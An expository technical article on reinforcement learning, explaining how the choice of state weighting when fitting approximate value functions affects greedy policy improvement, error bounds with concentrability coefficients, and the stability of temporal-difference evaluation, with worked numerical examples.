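# How the weighting of states in value fitting affects policy improvement

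## What does it mean to weight states when fitting a value function?

Reinforcement learning methods choose actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible over time. Many of them use a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, or state. Realistic problems have far too many states to estimate each one separately, so these methods fit an approximate value function with fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. The fit has errors, so whoever sets it up must choose a state weighting, which determines how much an error in one state counts relative to an error in another. This weighting can change which action the fitted values rank first, and therefore which policy, or way of acting, the method adopts next.

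### The decision problem

The standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state. Neither the reward nor these probabilities depend on earlier states or actions. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The weights over all steps add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

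The state value V_π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under policy π. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

The optimal value V∗(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. A greedy update replaces the current policy with one that chooses the action with the highest action value in each state. If the action values are exact, the update never makes the policy worse in any state, and repeating it enough times in a finite problem produces an optimal policy.

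*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a machine that is either good or worn. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and wears it out with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing either costs 0.5 and yields a good machine. At γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, with values of 5.34 and 4.31. In the worn state, replacing beats keeping by only 0.23. A fit that overstates only the value of keeping a worn machine by 0.3 therefore reverses the greedy choice, while a fit that overstates both actions by 3 leaves it unchanged. A least-squares fit aims for small errors on average, which doesn't guarantee the correct order of actions that the greedy update requires.

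### The weighted fit

Let F be the function class, meaning every value function that the chosen approximation can represent. The weighted fit to the value of policy π is

V̂ = the f in F that minimises Σ_s w(s) [f(s) − V_π(s)]²

where the state weighting w is a probability distribution over states. Another name for V̂ is the weighted projection of V_π onto F. For action values the formula is the same, with a further sum over actions inside it. The weights define what "close" means. Take a value function that is off by 1 in the good state of Rawat's machine and by 3 in the worn state. With equal weights its root-mean-square error is 2.24. With weights of 0.947 and 0.053, which are the visit frequencies of a cautious crew that replaces the machine nine times in ten, Rawat gets 1.19 for the same two errors.

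V_π is not known in advance, so in practice the formula uses a substitute. One substitute is the total discounted reward observed after a visit to the state, which leaves the best fit unchanged on average. Another is the next reward plus γ times the current value estimate for the next state. Using this second substitute is called bootstrapping, and with it the weights also affect whether repeated fitting converges.

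If F contains V_π, the weights hardly matter, because the fit can drive the error to zero in every state, and any weighting that leaves no state out gives the same answer. Otherwise, lowering the error in some states raises it in others. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, make this point about the closely related Bellman error, the mismatch between a state's estimate and its one-step target. They trace the worst cases to aliased states, which the approximation forces to share nearly the same value although their rewards and next states differ. They also note that squaring emphasises states with large errors, so a lightly weighted state with a huge error can still dominate the fit.

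The weights matter less when the neural network is large enough to fit every state well, but they can still matter when data is limited. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on small problems with known exact solutions, small networks ended well short of the best function in their class, while large networks could carry out the projection almost perfectly. It also reports overfitting when the method had to learn from samples. If a method draws its training examples according to w, a state of weight 0.001 appears about ten times in 10,000 draws, and the estimate there is poor however flexible the network.

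### State aggregation and a two-state example

The effect of the weights is easiest to see under state aggregation, an approximation that sorts states into groups and gives every state in a group the same value. The weighted sum of squares then splits into one separate problem per group, and the number that minimises weighted squared error within a group is the weighted average. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, writes it out. For a state s in group G,

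V̂(s) = Σ_{y in G} w(y) V_π(y) / Σ_{y in G} w(y)

Therefore, only the relative weights within a group matter. Moving weight from one group to another does not change an exact fit, as long as every group keeps some weight.

Suppose states A and B share a group. Going left is worth 10 in A and 0 in B. Going right is worth 0 in A and 4 in B. Two weightings give these fitted values for the group:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Fitted value of left | Fitted value of right | Greedy choice |
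|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | left |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | right |

Both rows have the same true action values and the same function class, so the difference in policy comes only from the weights. The policy switches when A carries 2/7 of the weight, about 0.29.

Under aggregation, a greedy policy has to take the same action in every state in the group, and neither action is good in both A and B. Fitting selects the action with the higher average value under w. For a single decision, that is the best available choice if w matches how often the agent is in A and in B when it decides. Suppose the agent is in B four times out of five, but its designer fitted with equal weights. The agent then goes left and averages 2, when going right would have averaged 3.2. Choosing well over many decisions is harder, because the current action affects how often the agent returns to A or B.

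A measure of how much damage the grouping itself can do comes from Russo (2020), in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*. The aggregation error ε is the smallest number for which

|Q_π(s, a) − Q_π(s′, a)| ≤ ε

holds for every action a, every pair of states s and s′ in the same group, and every policy π that treats the states of a group alike. In the example ε is at least 10, the gap between the two values of going left. This condition is weaker than asking that grouped states have similar rewards and similar transitions, since different rewards can offset different futures. It is stricter than asking for similar action values under the optimal policy alone, and Russo warns that bounds based on it can be quite conservative.

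### Two ways to count visits

If the weights ought to reflect how often the agent is in each state, there has to be a definition of "how often", and the literature uses two. Write ρ for the distribution of starting states and P_π(s, s′) for the probability that policy π leads from s to s′ in one step. The discounted occupancy is

η_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(the state at time t is s), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

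The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. The stationary distribution d_π is the long-run share of time in each state, which one more step of the policy leaves unchanged. Written as balance equations, the two differ by a single ingredient:

η_π(s′) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_s η_π(s) P_π(s, s′)

d_π(s′) = Σ_s d_π(s) P_π(s, s′)

Russo interprets the first equation as a process with resets. At each step, the system restarts from ρ with probability 1−γ, and η_π(s) is the fraction of time this process spends in s. The occupancy therefore depends on where runs begin and gives more weight to states reached early. The stationary distribution does not depend on the starting state, as long as the policy can get from every state to every other.

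For the machine under its best policy, the stationary distribution puts 0.667 on the good state and 0.333 on the worn state. Starting from a good machine, the discounted occupancy at γ = 0.9 is 0.690 for good and 0.310 for worn. The good state's share of this occupancy rises to 0.8 at γ = 0.5 and falls to 0.669 at γ = 0.99.

In practice, discounted occupancy and undiscounted visits often get mixed up. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method that adjusts the policy directly by gradient steps, is based on a formula that weights states by discounted occupancy. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that implementations instead run the current policy, store the states it visits and sample from them uniformly. This weights states by undiscounted visits, that is, by the stationary distribution in continuing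 tasks and by average visits per episode in episodic tasks. The paper proves that the gap between the discounted and undiscounted distributions shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches one, so the mismatch is mostly harmless for long horizons.

### The weightings in use

Visits are only one possible basis for the weights. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) distinguishes two purposes of a weighting. It can reflect which states matter to whoever will use the values, or it can be chosen for training because it leads to a good result under some other weighting. The paper calls the first kind of choice "subjective". In its examples, someone about to deploy a policy in episodes may care only about the starting states, because the value there is the expected return of an episode, while someone worried about rare catastrophes may want accurate values in states that the agent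 almost never sees.

For policy improvement, the more useful division is between fixed weightings, which the designer chooses in advance, and adaptive weightings, which the method recomputes as the policy changes.

| Weighting | Weight on state s | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the same for every state | fixed |
| Starting distribution | the chance that a run begins in s | fixed |
| Designer's prior | a judgement of how much s matters | fixed |
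| Current visits | η_π(s) or d_π(s) for the current policy | adaptive |
| Stored data, closed log | the share of s in the log | fixed |
| Stored data, replay buffer | the share of s among visits by recent policies | adaptive, with a lag |

Stored data can give fixed weights, as with a log from an earlier policy, or weights that change. A replay buffer, the running store of past experience from which many deep-learning methods train, adds visits from each new policy, but old visits dilute the new ones. Fu and colleagues observe that with a large buffer the weights barely change from one fit to the next. They also test weighting each state-action pair in proportion to its current Bellman error, which is adaptive in a different sense because the weights change with the errors of the fit rather than the policy's visits.

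### Where the weights enter the loop

Approximate policy iteration puts the pieces together. Russo studies it in an idealised form, with exact action values as the target of the fit. Start from some policy π_1. Then, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Set the weights w_t. **The weights enter here.** Under a fixed weighting w_t is the same in every round; under an adaptive one it is, for example, η_π for the current policy π_t.
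2. Fit the action values: Q̂_t is the Q in F that minimises Σ_s Σ_a w_t(s) [Q(s, a) − Q_π(s, a)]², with π = π_t.
3. Make the greedy update: π_{t+1}(s) is the action a with the highest Q̂_t(s, a), in every state s.

The third step does not use the weights. It treats the fitted values as correct in every state, including states that had almost no weight in the fit. Exact action values guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the old one, but this guarantee is lost when Q̂_t replaces Q_π. Adaptive weights alone do not restore it, because they reflect how often π_t visits each state, and the updated policy π_{t+1} may visit states at different frequencies.

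Approximate value iteration is a related method that does not evaluate a policy. It fits a value function to the best one-step target, max_a [r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)], then uses the fitted function to compute the next target. Each fit uses the state weights in the same way.

### Measuring the loss

To compare weightings one needs a measure of how bad the resulting policy is. The obvious candidate is the shortfall V∗(s) − V_π(s), but it grows with the horizon for an uninteresting reason. A policy that gives up 0.1 of reward at every step has a shortfall of 1 at γ = 0.9 and of 10 at γ = 0.99, though it acts equally badly in both cases. Per-period regret removes this effect:

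per-period regret from s = (1−γ) [V∗(s) − V_π(s)]

The per-period regret in the example is 0.1 at either discount factor. Russo averages this regret over the starting distribution, and the result equals the difference in average reward per step between the optimal policy and π in the process with resets. Van Roy mostly uses the regret from the worst state. When the machine starts in good condition, a policy that never replaces anything has a value of 3.45 and the optimal policy has a value of 5.34, so the per-period regret is 0.19.

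If a factor of 1/(1−γ) remains in an error bound after this normalisation, the loss at each step may itself grow as the horizon lengthens. Van Roy explains why a fair comparison does not require multiplying the approximation error by 1−γ as well, for problems in which every state can be reached from every other. As γ approaches one, the part of V∗ that grows without limit is the same constant in every state. Aggregation can represent a constant exactly by adding it to every group, so the distance from V∗ to the nearest aggregated function stays bounded. Any constant shared by two action values also cancels in their difference, such as the difference that defines ε.

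## Which states' errors harm the next policy, and what do the error bounds say?

A fitting error that changes the action chosen in a state does harm only if the new policy reaches that state. The performance difference lemma makes this exact, and the loss from a single update follows from it in a few lines.

### The performance difference lemma

Take the current policy π and any other policy π′. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π all along. For starting distribution ρ, the lemma is

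(1−γ) Σ_s ρ(s) [V_π′(s) − V_π(s)] = Σ_s η_π′(s) A_π(s, π′(s))

The left side is the change in value per step. The right side averages the advantages of the new actions over the new policy's discounted occupancy.

The derivation uses runs that follow π′ for the first k steps and π from then on. At k = 0 the run follows π throughout, and as k grows it becomes a run of π′. Going from k to k + 1 changes only the choice at time k, in the state π′ has reached by then, and this changes the expected return by γ^k times the advantage there. Adding up the changes for all k gives the whole difference in value, and the discounted count of the states visited under π′ is η_π′ divided by 1−γ. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, derives the same identity in one line of matrix algebra. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for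 Average-Reward MDPs*, give the undiscounted version, in which the new policy's stationary distribution replaces its occupancy.

Rawat's machine provides a check on the lemma. Suppose the machine starts in good condition, γ is 0.9, and the current policy never replaces it. Under that policy, replacing a worn machine once has an advantage of 0.609. The policy that always replaces a worn machine spends 0.310 of its discounted time in the worn state, so the lemma gives a gain of 0.310 × 0.609 = 0.189 per step, which equals the old policy's per-period regret. The old policy spends 0.818 of its discounted time in the worn state, so weighting by its visits instead would give a gain of 0.498, more than two and a half times the correct value.

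The advantages therefore come from the old policy and the weights from the new one. This makes choosing a state weighting awkward, because the new policy doesn't exist until the fit is finished.

Suppose the action values of states A and B, which shared a group in the earlier example, are those of a policy that goes right in both. Switching to left gains 10 in A and loses 4 in B. If nothing else changes, the switch improves the policy when A accounts for more than 2/7 of the time the new policy spends in the group. The weighted fit gives left the higher value when A carries more than 2/7 of the group's weight. The two thresholds are the same, so the fit leads to the correct choice here if its weights match the visits of the policy that goes left. Weights taken from the old policy's visits can lead to the wrong choice.

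### The loss from one greedy update

Now let π′ be the greedy policy for a fitted Q̂, and let e(s) be the largest error in state s, meaning the maximum of |Q̂(s, a) − Q_π(s, a)| over actions a. Then

Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, π′(s)) − e(s) ≥ Q̂(s, π(s)) − e(s) ≥ Q_π(s, π(s)) − 2e(s)

The first and last steps exchange true values for fitted ones, at a cost of e(s) each time. The middle step holds because π′ picks the action with the highest fitted value. The advantage of the new action is therefore at least −2e(s), and the lemma turns this into a bound on the damage:

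loss per step from one update ≤ 2 Σ_s η_π′(s) e(s)

The same argument, with the best action in place of π(s), shows that the new action falls short of the best one by at most 2e(s). If the best action leads every other action by more than that, the update selects it. For the machine under its best policy, replacing leads by 0.23 in the worn state, so any error below 0.115 there is harmless. Larger errors may be harmless too. The earlier fit overstates both actions by 3, which gives a bound of 6, but the actual loss is zero.

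### From the new visits to the fitting weights

Fitting keeps errors small on average under w, while the bound needs them small on average under η_π′. To get from one to the other, multiply and divide by w(s) and take the largest ratio outside the sum:

Σ_s η_π′(s) e(s) ≤ C Σ_s w(s) e(s), where C = max_s η_π′(s) / w(s)

Suppose a state carries 1% of the fitting weight and the new policy spends 50% of its time there, a ratio of 50. If the error is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, the average absolute error is 0.01 when weighted by the fitting weights and 0.5 when weighted by the new policy's visits.

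For squared errors the ratio sits inside the square root, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √50, or about 7.1. In the same example it goes from 0.1 to 0.71. The smaller multiplier helps little, because the isolated error already makes the root-mean-square error ten times as large as the average absolute error. The root-mean-square version does suit least squares, because the fit minimises squared errors summed over actions, and this sum is at least e(s)² in each state. The loss per step is therefore at most 2√(C × remaining weighted squared error). If the new policy visits a state that had no weight, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

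*On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this step for problems with one decision per run. The ratio then only needs to compare how often the optimal policy takes each action with how often that action appears in the data, because the starting situations are the same for both. When a run has many decisions, each action also affects which states come later, so the mismatch can compound.

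### The worst-case bound over many updates

The classical analysis of approximate policy iteration avoids the question of weights by assuming that the fitted state values are off by at most ε in every state. (This ε is a fitting error, separate from the aggregation error that shares its letter.) After enough rounds, the policies satisfy

max_s [V∗(s) − V_π(s)] ≤ 2γε / (1−γ)²

up to a term that vanishes as the rounds continue. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, traces it to the results that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gathered in 1996. The right side is 180ε at γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε at γ = 0.99.

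A single update contributes one of the two horizon factors. If the values are off by ε, one-step lookahead gives action values that are off by γε, because the next state's value is discounted by γ. By the argument above, the new policy can lose 2γε at each step, which adds up to 2γε/(1−γ) over the horizon. *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026) has a per-round term of the same form for a smoothed variant of the method, again with a uniform error ε.

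The other factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from repetition. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the optimal value by γ and then adds a new loss of up to 2γε/(1−γ), so the distance eventually settles at no more than 2γε/(1−γ)². Measuring regret per period removes one of the two factors, leaving bounds of 18ε and 198ε in the two cases. These bounds still grow with the horizon, and a later section gives an example where the regret grows at the same rate.

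The same expression covers approximate value iteration, with ε as the largest error in fitting the one-step target. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives the short proof. The fitting errors accumulate, but the value function eventually comes within ε/(1−γ) of V∗, and the greedy policy's value then falls short of optimal by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times that distance. If the iteration converges, which is not guaranteed, Munos bounds the shortfall by 2/(1−γ) times the Bellman error of the limit. This bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ) and is better whenever γ exceeds one half.

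### Munos's weighted bounds

Least squares doesn't control ε, the largest error in any state. A fit with a small average error can still be far off in one state, and in general, converting a bound on the average absolute error into a bound on the largest error multiplies the bound by the number of states. Munos instead tracked where each round's errors end up.

An error in round k affects the policy of round n through the states that certain runs reach. Such a run starts from ρ and follows the final policy for a while. It then follows either the optimal policy for n − k steps, or the successive policies from the newest back to that of round k + 1. Old errors fade by γ^(n−k). The visits that matter therefore belong to mixtures of policies, most of which nobody knows in advance, and Munos covers them all by taking the worst case. For m steps, let

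c(m) = the maximum, over all sequences of m policies and all states s, of Pr(the state at time m is s) / w(s)

The concentrability coefficients average this over the horizon:

C₁ = (1−γ) Σ_m γ^m c(m), with m = 0, 1, 2, … and c(0) set to 1

C₂ = (1−γ)² Σ_m m γ^(m−1) c(m), with m = 1, 2, 3, …

The extra factor of m in C₂ comes from the number of ways to split m steps between the final policy and the earlier part of the run. A cruder coefficient, C(w), is the largest ratio P(s′ | s, a)/w(s′) over all single transitions, and it is always at least as large as C₂.

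If every fit has a root-mean-square error of at most ε under w, Munos bounds the root-mean-square shortfall from V∗ under ρ by 2γ√C₂ ε/(1−γ)². Replacing C₂ with C(w) gives a bound on the shortfall in the worst state. For average absolute errors, the coefficient appears without the square root. The bound based on the Bellman error of a converged value function needs only C₁.

How tight these bounds are depends on how strongly the problem can concentrate an agent in a few states. With N states and uniform weights, all the coefficients are 1 if every transition is uniformly random. If some policy sends every state to the same place, they are all N, and the weighted bound is no improvement. If every policy permutes the states, C(w) is N because the transitions are deterministic, but C₁ and C₂ are 1 because the distribution over states stays uniform.

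Munos's example is a line of N states, with a reward of 1 at either end and moves left or right that succeed nine times in ten. C(w) again equals N. But c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m, because visits concentrate slowly even under a policy that always moves left. At γ = 0.9, this keeps C₂ below 18.1 however long the line is. Munos fits a straight line to the values. Its average absolute error is 2/N, while the smallest worst-case error a straight line can achieve is one half. With 1,000 states, the weighted bound limits the average shortfall to about 6.5. The classical bound is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10.

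### Which coefficient each algorithm carries

C₁ and C₂ demand that w cover every state that any sequence of policies could reach. Scherrer's 2014 comparison asks which algorithms get by with less, and it introduces two milder coefficients that involve only the optimal policy π∗. The mildest is

C∗ = max_s η_π∗(s) / w(s)

The other coefficient, written C∗₁ here, has the same form as C₁, but with c(m) computed step by step for π∗ alone. The error δ in the comparison is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one, averaged under the training weights. By the earlier argument, δ is at most twice the average of e(s). The horizon factors apply to V∗ − V_π, so each row has one fewer factor if the loss is measured as per-period regret. The comparison omits constants and vanishing terms.

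| Algorithm | Coefficient | Horizon factor | Error | Rounds needed, in order of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | C₂ | 1/(1−γ)² | δ | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) |
| The same, second bound | C₁ | 1/(1−γ)² | δ log(1/δ) | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) |
| Conservative policy iteration | C∗ | 1/(1−γ)² | δ | 1/δ² |
| The same, second bound | C₁ | 1/(1−γ)³ | δ log(1/δ) | log(1/δ)/(δ(1−γ)) |
| Policy search by dynamic programming | C∗ | 1/(1−γ)² | δ log(1/δ) | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) |
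| The same, second bound | C∗₁ | 1/(1−γ) | δ | log(1/δ)/(1−γ) |

Conservative policy iteration mixes a little of the greedy policy into the current policy at each round. It trains on the states that the current policy visits in runs starting from w, so the w in its coefficient is the restart distribution.

Policy search by dynamic programming keeps every policy it has produced and runs them from newest to oldest, one step each. Its coefficient is mild because the new policy acts only once, followed by a sequence whose value the fit has already estimated, so the new policy's own later visits never enter the proof. But the method needs more memory with every round. Scherrer also analyses a compromise that loops over the last m policies. One of its bounds has a horizon factor of 1/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)), which at γ = 0.99 is 10,000 for m = 1 and about 384 for m = 30.

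The four coefficients form a strict order. If C₂ is finite then so is C₁, then C∗₁, then C∗, and each implication fails in reverse:

- C∗ can be finite while C∗₁ is infinite. Let the optimal policy walk through states 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, and let w equal its discounted occupancy. Then C∗ is 1. But the weight on state m shrinks like γ^m, so c(m) grows just fast enough to cancel the discounting, and the sum for C∗₁ diverges.
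- C∗₁ can be finite while C₁ is infinite, because C₁ also counts states that only bad policies reach. In Scherrer's other paper, the agent starts in a state with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No weighting can give all of those states a weight above some fixed minimum, so C₁ and C₂ are infinite whatever w is.
- C₁ can be finite while C₂ is infinite, if c(m) grows like 1/(m²γ^m). The terms of C₁ then shrink like 1/m², which has a finite sum, and those of C₂ like 1/m, which doesn't.

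Weighting states by the optimal policy's occupancy always makes C∗ equal to 1. Scherrer considers this a mild requirement because a good domain expert should be able to estimate where an optimal policy spends its time. That seems fair for a machine that wears out in a familiar way, but it is a lot to ask when nobody knows the optimal behaviour.

The 2014 paper also tests the algorithms on about 800 small random problems, using noisy linear fits with one parameter for every ten states. Standard approximate policy iteration was the most erratic method and tended to do worst on average, while policy search by dynamic programming did best overall. The differences between methods nearly vanished when each action could lead to many states. This agrees with the theory, since all the coefficients are moderate when transitions mix strongly. Two of the methods took the same small policy steps and differed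 only in their weights. Training on the current policy's visits gave slightly better average results than training on uniform weights.

### A chain that returns to its start

In a finite problem, every coefficient is finite as long as each state has some weight, but it can still be very large. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) illustrate this in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* with a chain called the combination lock. In each of N states, the agent can go right to the next state or left back to the first. Only the last state has a reward. If the policy that collected the data goes left with at least some fixed probability in every state, it takes exponentially many runs to learn or evaluate the policy that always goes right.

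Suppose the chain has 20 states, going right in the last state keeps the agent there, and the data come from a policy that chooses left or right by a coin toss. Getting from the first state to the last without a reset takes 19 right moves in a row, so only about one visit in 524,000 is to the last state. At γ = 0.99, the policy that always goes right spends 83% of its discounted time in that state. The ratio of this share to the state's weight in the fit is about 433,000. The square root of the ratio, which applies to root-mean-square errors, is still 658. Each state added to the chain multiplies the ratio by 1.98.

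With a better data policy, the ratio still grows with the number of states, but more slowly. If the policy goes left only one time in ten, the ratio is about 6 for 20 states and about 12,500 for 100. Uniform weights would give a ratio of 17 for 20 states. But uniform weights require data from all the states, which here means starting some of the training runs far along the chain. A later section discusses this remedy.

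### What an upper bound leaves open

A large coefficient means only that this proof can't rule out a bad policy. The weighting may still produce a good one, because the neglected states may have small errors, or errors that leave the best action ranked first. The bounds also don't separate the effect of the coefficient from that of the error it multiplies, since changing w changes both. For example, spreading the weight evenly lowers the ratio in the chain, but it may raise the errors in the states that a good policy visits most.

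The coefficients give little help in choosing weights. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) point out that even someone who knows which starting states matter can't use C₂ to find a good training distribution, because C₂ depends on how the problem responds to every possible policy. They write that, in practice, analyses just assume enough coverage for the coefficient to be bounded. Scherrer cautions that the ranking of algorithms depends on all of them reaching the same δ. Finding a good policy among randomised mixtures may be harder or easier than finding one among deterministic policies, and the table can't show which.

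Some condition on the mismatch seems unavoidable. Santos and colleagues cite a 2019 lower bound by Chen and Jiang that formally justifies assuming that the data are not too far from the visits that matter. But the bound doesn't show that the size of C₂ predicts performance.

### Mismatch terms in recent analyses

Newer proofs differ from older ones more in the algorithms they cover than in this dependence. Much recent work concerns policy mirror descent, which in each state trades off a high fitted value against a penalty for moving away from the current policy. With large steps, it approaches the greedy update. The method doesn't fix the weights used in the fit, and *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini, 2023) allows them to be any distribution at each round.

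Arda and Eryilmaz analyse this method for average reward. They measure the mismatch by χ, an upper limit on how many times more often the optimal policy visits any state than the current policy does. Their bound on the gap to the optimal policy shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/χ per round, down to a floor of χA + B. Here A bounds the effect of value errors averaged over the next policy's visits, as in the performance difference lemma, and B does the same for the optimal policy's visits. If χ is 50 and A and B are both 0.01, the bound shrinks by 2% per round and goes no lower than 0.51. Larger steps make the bound approach the floor faster but don't change the floor.

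They also explain why discounting makes the mismatch easier to bound. Under any policy, a discounted run spends at least a fraction (1−γ)ρ(s) of its time in state s, so the ratio is bounded if the starting distribution ρ includes every state. This bound can be weak. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, it is 100,000. Stationary distributions don't depend on the starting state, so this bound doesn't exist for average reward, and the proof has to assume that every policy visits every state.

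Other recent papers account for the mismatch in their assumptions. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) uses coverage coefficients like Munos's, and the fitting-error term in its bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which covers inferring rewards from observed behaviour, assumes concentrability for the state-action distributions that arise during its repeated regressions. The analysis in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) includes a ratio between the old policy's visits and the new one's.

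Bounding the largest action-value error directly avoids the ratio. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) does this for values that are linear in d features, by requiring that the training data cover the directions in which the features can vary. The bound is then roughly √d times the error due to the features' limited expressiveness, plus a term for incomplete optimisation. With 100 features the multiplier is about 10, however many states there are. However, Santos and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Wang, Foster and Kakade showing that evaluating a policy from stored data with a linear fit can take an impractical number of samples even when the data cover the features well.

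## Which weights keep the evaluation of a single policy stable?

The bounds so far take the error of each fit as given. With bootstrapped targets, the weights also influence how large that error becomes, and some weights can make it grow without limit even if the policy never changes.

### Fitting to bootstrapped targets

Each round starts from an estimate V̂ and computes a target for every state:

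(TV̂)(s) = r_π(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) V̂(s′)

Here r_π(s) is the expected reward in s under the policy π. Each round replaces V̂ with Π_w T V̂, where Π_w is the weighted projection onto the function class F. The true value V_π satisfies V_π = TV_π, and without the projection each round would shrink the largest error by a factor of γ. But the targets T V̂ usually lie outside F, and projecting them back can increase the error by more than the discounting reduced it.

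Temporal-difference learning makes the same kind of update in small steps. In its linear form, the estimate is V̂(s) = Σ_k θ_k φ_k(s), where the features φ_k are fixed functions of the state and the parameters θ_k are adjustable. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the one-step version changes each parameter by

step size × [r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)] × φ_k(s)

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, show that temporal-difference learning behaves on average like an incremental form of the projected iteration. They also explain why the instability is specific to bootstrapping. The total discounted reward after a visit to a state doesn't depend on the current estimate, so fitting to it converges under any weights, given suitable step sizes.

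### Why stationary weights work

Measure the size of a function f by its root mean square under the policy's stationary distribution, ‖f‖ = √(Σ_s d_π(s) f(s)²). Let f be the difference between two estimates. The transition step replaces f(s) with the average of f over the next states, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares:

Σ_s d_π(s) [Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) f(s′)]² ≤ Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_s′ P_π(s, s′) f(s′)² = Σ_s′ d_π(s′) f(s′)²

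The final equality holds because one more step of the policy leaves d_π unchanged. The transition step therefore never enlarges a difference in this norm, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

Projecting f in the same norm doesn't enlarge it either. For a linear class, f is the sum of its projection and a perpendicular remainder. By Pythagoras's theorem, their squared norms add up to that of f, so the projection is no larger than f. One full round therefore multiplies the distance between any two estimates by at most γ, and repeated fitting converges from any starting point to a single solution, V_TD.

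The same geometry bounds the error of that solution. Write Π for the projection under d_π:

‖V_TD − V_π‖² = ‖V_TD − ΠV_π‖² + ‖ΠV_π − V_π‖² ≤ γ² ‖V_TD − V_π‖² + ‖ΠV_π − V_π‖²

Rearranging gives

‖V_TD − V_π‖ ≤ 1/√(1−γ²) × ‖ΠV_π − V_π‖

The last factor is the smallest error that any function in the class can achieve. The multiplier is 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and about 7.1 at γ = 0.99. The main theorem of the 1997 paper has a larger multiplier, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The smaller multiplier appears in a footnote to that paper, with credit to V. Papavassiliou.

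The footnote also covers TD(λ), a family of methods whose targets average n-step returns of different lengths, with more weight on longer ones as λ rises from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier falls from 7.1 at λ = 0 to 2.4 at λ = 0.9. It reaches 1 at λ = 1, where the targets no longer use bootstrapping.

This result can be used without calculating d_π, because a single long run of the policy visits states at the frequencies d_π gives. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that temporal-difference learning on such a run converges with probability one. Their theorem requires step sizes that shrink suitably and a policy that can get from every state to every other.

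Weighting states by their stationary probabilities guarantees stability only if the approximation is also linear. In an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, three states have zero rewards and equal stationary probabilities, and a single parameter moves the value estimate along a spiral. The transition step brings the estimate closer to the correct value of zero, but the point on the spiral nearest to this new target is farther from zero than the previous estimate, so the estimates diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived and leave open whether standard neural networks can fail in this way.

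### Divergence with two states

Other weights can cause divergence even in a linear fit. Suppose that two states have estimated values θ and 2θ, both lead to the second state, and all rewards are zero. The true values are zero, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Both targets are 2γθ, and the next fit picks the θ′ that minimises

w₁(θ′ − 2γθ)² + w₂(2θ′ − 2γθ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ′ = θ × γ(2w₁ + 4w₂) / (w₁ + 4w₂)

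In the long run, the policy spends all its time in the second state. When all the weight is on that state, each fit multiplies θ by γ, which matches the theory. With equal weights, each fit multiplies θ by 1.2γ, or 1.188 at γ = 0.99, so a θ that starts at 1 grows to about 31 after 20 fits and about 5,500 after 50.

The first state causes the divergence because its target is nearly twice its current estimate, and raising θ to meet that target also raises the value of the second state, on which the next target depends. Weight on the second state counteracts this, but at γ = 0.99 the fits converge only if that state has more than 96% of the weight. At γ = 0.9 it needs more than two thirds, and at γ = 0.5 or below the fits don't diverge under any weighting. Smaller steps don't help, because temporal-difference updates with the same weights diverge under the same condition, only more slowly.

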